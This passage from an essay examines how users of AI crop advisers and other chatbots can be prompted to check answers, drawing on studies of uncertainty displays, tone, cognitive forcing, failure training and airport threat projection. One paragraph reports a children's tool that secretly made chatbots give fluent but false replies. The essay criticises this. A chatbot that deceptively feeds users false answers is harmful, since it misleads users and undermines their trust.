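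Field schools also take time that poor farmers may not have. Of the studies that Waddington and colleagues reviewed, seven found that gender, cultural norms or poverty kept some farmers from taking part, and seven reported high drop-out. Tricot's small plots reduce the land each farmer risks, and ratings and codes need no land. But farmers can use these checks only for narrower questions, and someone has to keep paying for the organisers or the call centre.

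Farmers can also stop checking because they trust a certificate. Suppose a dealer sells 20 bottles of fake weedkiller with forged labels. If one buyer in ten checks the code on the label, there is an 88% chance that at least one will discover the fraud. If farmers trust the label so much that only one in a hundred checks, the chance falls to 18%. A few careful buyers can therefore protect everyone else, as long as they report what they find. Gilligan and colleagues warn that if hardly anyone verifies, "the label has no meaning".

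Certificates also go out of date. In the *Restoring Trust* trial in Tanzania, farmers bought urea based on samples that were two or three years old. The certificates for Ugandan seed dealers showed the year, so a farmer could at least see how old a shop's score was, and the researchers collected new ratings for the next season.

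## Which designs keep users of AI advisers checking?

A company that runs an AI adviser can use any answer to prompt the user to check, without needing training plots or a call centre. Under the checking rule, such a design can improve the user's estimate of p (the error rate), lower c (the cost of a check) or raise d (the chance that a check catches an error). It can also give her feedback she would otherwise never get. Researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions with people who had no crop at stake, so applying the results to farmers is an inference.

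### Telling users when to doubt an answer

The most common design is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom already thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" got about four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5. These ratings don't show whether either phrase makes people check. A notice under every answer also doesn't show which answers to check, and Wu never noticed his. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may stop seeing such notices, or take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

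A chatbot can instead show how unsure it is of each answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the chatbot's uncertainty, either as one score for the whole answer, as scores in a diagram of its reasoning steps, or as shading behind each word. Everyone could click links or search the web before deciding.

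The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty display. Shading words raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%. None of the displays made people's own answers significantly more accurate.

Fewer checks can be an improvement if people focus them on wrong answers, and there was some sign that people with the diagram did this. They searched on 34% of the questions the chatbot got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without any display showed no clear difference. But chatbots are often overconfident, so a wrong answer may come with a high confidence score. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which the wording "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while a more impersonal phrase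 worked less well.

A chatbot's tone might also affect how reliable it seems. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned the 199 participants in their browser study to either a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, or a neutral one that gave the same answers. Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people opened outside pages, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of checking with the warm chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of the odds with the neutral one to three times as high.

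People had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues treat this as a hidden cause of over-reliance. But the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large, though it just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not the answer is right. A plain tone is an easy precaution, but this study gives no reason to expect it to make people check more.

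Users could aim their checks better if they knew the error rate for each type of question. In the earlier example with routine and pest questions, that knowledge cut a farmer's costs by nearly half. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for this, including one who wanted to know "What categories are more reliable?" In 2023 Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested short descriptions of where an AI system did well or badly, with 225 people who judged reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. They found the descriptions could help people spot the system's failures and rely on it where it was accurate.

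A company can build such a record much faster than a farmer can. If experts grade 100 pest answers and find 30 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 22% and 40%. A typical Kenyan user would need most of a year to get 20 answers, and if six were wrong, the range would be 15% to 52%. The graders should test the whole service, since Kpodo recommends assessing systems and processes as well as models. A record based on typed questions would leave out the errors that speech recognition adds.

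The record also goes out of date when the company changes the model. A user notified of the change would know that her earlier checks, which found no errors, were of a different adviser. The notice would be most useful if it named the topics that experts had graded again, because "we have improved our answers" gives her no reason to check any of them. This argument is based on the stopping rule, not on a trial. A company that sends a notice after every small change will probably teach people to ignore the notices.

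### Making a check easier or more revealing

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone (summarised in *AI Watchdog*, 2026). In other research, explanations made people accept wrong recommendations more often.

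If a chatbot diagnoses a fungal wilt in a farmer's tomatoes, it could tell her to cut a stem and hang the cut end in a glass of clean water for a few minutes. Milky threads flowing from the stem would point to bacterial wilt, which a fungicide will not cure. This test uses only one stem and the evidence comes from the plant, so it is more useful to her than an explanation that the fungus thrives in damp weather. She still depends on the chatbot for the rule about milky threads, so agronomists should write these tests in advance instead of leaving the language model to make them up.

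Links to sources lower c, but they may do little for d. In Villavicencio and colleagues' group without uncertainty displays, people answering medical questions had links within easy reach and clicked them on more than half of the questions, far more often than ChatGPT users did in the study of references. Yet when the chatbot was wrong, this group got only 53% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. People can use a link to check that a source supports a claim, but not that the source is right or applies to this patient or this field.

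Helping people find errors faster may also fail to improve their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing AI agents' work. When people were given a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

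Another easy way to check advice is to ask a second AI system. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. But the same person did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more, so the difference may come from the people rather than the checking. This result is therefore weak support for building a second chatbot into the first.

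For hard cases, the adviser can withhold its answer and refer the user to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested part of this idea with clinicians. Their system hid predictions likely to be harmful and told clinicians it was abstaining. This undid some of the damage from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more conditions when the system abstained. They may have taken the abstention to mean that nothing was wrong. A farmer could make the same mistake, so a referral should warn her that the plant may still be diseased, and tell her who will answer and when.

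### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they can accept a recommendation. A system might have users give their own answer first, wait for its advice, or say why the advice could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did, but that people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

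A farmer's own guess can help her decide when to check a chatbot's diagnosis, even if she is much less accurate than the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot names the right disease 90% of the time, she does so 60% of the time, and they never name the same wrong disease. They will disagree on 46% of questions, and the chatbot will be wrong in 22% of those cases. If she writes down her guess and checks only when they disagree, each check is more than twice as likely to find an error as it would be if she checked every answer. She can skip the other 54% of questions because both are right when they agree. This works only if she guesses before seeing the chatbot's answer. It works less well for diseases that look alike, because she and the chatbot may make the same mistake.

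Forcing doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* reports that three versions of it failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have made people more inclined to follow the AI.

Asking users for reasons afterwards has a similar weakness. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which students had to justify in writing each AI suggestion they adopted for their academic writing. They became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, but some wrote superficial justifications and others didn't know enough to judge the suggestions. Likewise, a farmer who knows nothing about a herbicide can't usefully object to a recommendation to use it, even if the app makes her wait before accepting.

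### Asking what happened afterwards

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people respond to an adviser's record. An AI adviser could provide feedback even to users who have stopped checking. Two weeks after recommending spraying, it could message farmers to ask whether the spots had spread, then tell them what others had reported. The Pakistani call centre that asked farmers about their cows' pregnancies gave them similar feedback on veterinary workers.

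Plant disease is harder to follow up than pregnancy, because many crops recover without treatment. Reports from farmers who sprayed mean little unless the company also asks some who did not. Suppose spots stop spreading in 75% of sprayed fields and 60% of unsprayed ones. With 40 reports from each group, a gap that size could easily be chance, but with 400 from each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Only a large service can collect that many reports on one disease in one season. The two groups must also be similar, since farmers may spray the worst fields first.

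The success rate calculated from replies can also be misleading. If 90% of farmers whose crop recovered answer the message and only 40% of the others do, a true success rate of 70% will look like 84%. The company could phone some of the farmers who didn't reply to find out how their results differ. Farmers may also tire of being asked, which is a reason to follow up only on expensive advice.

### Training people on failures

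Users of an adviser that rarely fails get little practice at catching failures, but trainers can provide some. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Everyone was told that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the problem. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

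A companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, shows how narrow such lessons can be. It used a different kind of failure, in which the aid did not report a fault. During practice, about half of the 23 engineering students dealt with ten faults, two of which the aid did not report. The others were only warned that the aid could fail.

| Failure in the test | Students who only heard a warning | Students who had met silences in training |
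|---|---|---|
| First silence: did not notice the fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Second silence: did not notice in time | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: followed it | About three in four | About three in four |

The first group learned as much from one real failure as the second had learned from the training, but neither group had learned to doubt a diagnosis. A farm adviser can likewise miss a disease or name the wrong one, and practice at catching missed diseases may not prepare a farmer to catch a wrong diagnosis.

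The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people's bias towards automated advice. Training greatly reduced one kind of error in this test, so the conclusion fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the test began straight after the training and lasted 100 minutes, so it can't show whether the training would still have helped a month later.

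Airports continue training security officers during real work by showing them false threats. Threat image projection adds a picture of a bomb or another banned item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the officer spots it. Real bombs are so rare that airports could not otherwise tell how well officers were looking. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes how airports use these records to measure detection rates. It adds that the European Union limits screening to 20 minutes at a time to stop performance from falling, though researchers know little about how performance changes over a shift.

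Planted images have to look real, or officers could learn to spot bad editing instead of bombs. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied how officers respond to planted images that look artificial. In related research, screeners judged that 24% of a sample of planted images had visible flaws. Planted chatbot errors would have the same weakness if they were cruder than real ones.

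### Why not plant wrong advice for farmers?

Planting errors to test users is riskier in farming than in airport screening. Airport officers know that some of the threats they see are fakes planted as tests. If an officer misses one, the system can reveal the test at once and nobody is hurt. A farmer who misses a planted error may act on it and spray her crop. She would bear the loss without having agreed to the risk, and the spray could drift onto a neighbour's field.

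Deliberately sending farmers wrong answers would be unsafe even with prompt corrections, because phones lose their signal or run out of charge, and farmers pass advice on to others who would never see the correction. If the makers of FarmerChat sent each of its million users one wrong answer a year and the correction came too late for 1%, 10,000 farmers could act on advice the makers knew was false. The wrong answers would also give farmers a good reason to distrust FarmerChat's sound advice.

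Hidden errors can teach users the wrong lesson, even in a classroom. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that students used to set up their own chatbots. If a student's instructions were poor, the tool rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but false until the instructions improved. Students saw no sign of this and could not turn it off. Unlike farmers, they did not risk losing crops, but they might have concluded that a well-instructed chatbot doesn't make things up.

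Labelled practice cases avoid most of this harm. Once a month, the adviser could show a farmer a photograph and an old answer to somebody else's question, ask whether she would follow it and what she would check first, and then explain what happened. Wu's spraying plan would make a good case. About half of the answers should be right, or she will learn to reject them all. The rest should include both missed diseases and wrong diagnoses. In *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue that farmers need to be able to question and evaluate AI tools, and practice cases are one way to teach this.

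Farmers know that a labelled practice case is a test, so these cases can't show how alert farmers are on an ordinary day. Planted errors could still test the agronomists who review an adviser's drafts. Like airport officers, the agronomists would know that some of what they check is false, and the software could block every planted draft from reaching a farmer, even if the agronomist approved it.

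Another way to keep people alert is to have them occasionally do the work themselves. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported a flight simulator experiment in which people took over the monitored task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. They had been poor at catching the automation's failures before this, and caught significantly more once the automation resumed. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes US aviation guidance that tells pilots to maintain their manual flying skills, and proposes that surgeons likewise practise without AI and take regular tests. This proposal is based on aviation, not on results from surgery. Once a month, a farmer could diagnose a sick plant before opening the app, which would also show her whether she could still do it.

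### Do people get used to the prompts?

Even if a prompt to check advice works in a half-hour experiment, people may ignore it after a month. The field study in *Safety Nudges* lasted two weeks, longer than most. A browser extension sent each reply that 45 frequent users got from ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which looked for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. The extension hid the findings in the first week and showed them in the second.

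Nearly everyone said the warnings made them more aware of possible harms, but their conversations changed little. After a flagged reply, 10.8% of users' next messages challenged it, asked for a source or tried to check a fact when the flag was visible, compared with 8.7% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of these messages asked the chatbot to justify its reply, which isn't checking. The chat records also would not show whether users searched in another window.

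The tool flagged 44% of replies in the second week, so a flag did little to identify the answers most worth checking. Unflagged replies also reassured some people, one of whom felt "more comfortable trusting" them, although the auditing model's verdict on whether a conversation had a problem matched the researchers' only 75% of the time. The researchers also paid a bonus of up to $40 for rating the warnings, which gave people a reason to keep reading them that ordinary users would not have.

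| Design | How long people used it | Evidence on wear |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty displays | About 24 minutes for the whole study | None |
| Warnings inside chats | One week | Too short to show a decline |
| Failures during training | 100 minutes after training | None beyond that session |
| Planted threats at airports | A continuing part of the job | Artificial-looking images may weaken the method |

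Prompts to check may lose their effect with longer use. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many automatic alerts that they begin to dismiss them. The obvious remedy is to prompt people less often and only when it matters. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls this "selective friction" and describes a yellow flag that appears only when the model's uncertainty is high. This approach depends on that uncertainty being accurate and on users having learned what the flag means.

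### An adviser with 100 expert checks a week

In an invented example, a company's AI crop-disease adviser answers 1,000 questions a week, and the company's agronomists have time to review 100. The company has graded enough past answers to estimate how often each kind is wrong, and it knows roughly what a mistake costs.

| Kind of question | Questions a week | Error rate (p) | Chance a review catches an error (d) | Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Average saving per review |
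|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, cheap treatment | 600 | 3% | 90% | 20 | 0.5 |
| Clear photo, costly spray | 200 | 5% | 80% | 100 | 4 |
| Unclear photo, cheap treatment | 50 | 30% | 80% | 20 | 4.8 |
| Unclear photo, costly spray | 120 | 25% | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| Product new to the crop | 30 | 10% | 90% | 500 | 45 |

If the agronomists pick 100 questions at random, they save farmers about 510 a week. If they start with the answers most likely to be wrong, they save 1,240, but spend half their time on cheap treatments. If they start with the questions where a review saves the most, they review all 30 about new products and 70 about costly sprays with unclear photos, and save 2,750.

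They should give up a little of that saving to test the estimates. If they keep ten reviews for answers chosen at random from the kinds that would otherwise get no check, the other 90 save 2,550. The service could then work like this:

1. The adviser sorts each question by the graded record for its type and the quality of the photo, and doesn't rely on the language model's own stated confidence. For the 150 questions in the last two rows, it asks the farmer what she thinks is wrong before it answers.
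2. Ninety of those go to an agronomist, who makes a diagnosis before opening the adviser's draft. The farmer gets a message asking her not to spray yet, warning that the plant may still be diseased, and giving a time for the reply.
3. For the other 60, all with unclear photos and costly sprays, the adviser names the two likeliest diseases and one observation that would tell them apart. If this catches half of the errors and costs her 5, it saves her 12.5 on average.
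4. The remaining 850 farmers get a plain answer at once. Agronomists review ten of these answers afterwards and send a correction if they find a mistake.
5. Two weeks later, the adviser asks a sample of farmers what happened, including some who didn't spray.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that explain the alternatives when the AI's confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. Step 3 borrows from these systems. The same observation would not be worthwhile for a clear photo and an expensive spray, because it would cost 5 and save only 2.5.

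The random reviews are meant to catch confident mistakes. Over four weeks, about 28 of them would cover clear photos with cheap treatments. If the error rate for those cases is 3%, the agronomists should find about one mistake. If it has risen to 15%, they should find about four, and the company should change the table. The old error rates may not hold for a new model, so more of the 100 reviews should be random until the agronomists have graded enough of its answers.

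A farmer who asks 25 questions a year would see about four prompts, and the adviser's first answer would be wrong for roughly one in five of those prompted questions. That is far fewer than the browser extension showed, but she might still learn to dismiss them. To find out, the company could give a random half of farmers fewer prompts for a whole season and ask both groups to send a photograph of what they observed. If the share of farmers who send one falls between the first month and the last, and falls less in the group with fewer prompts, the adviser is prompting too often.
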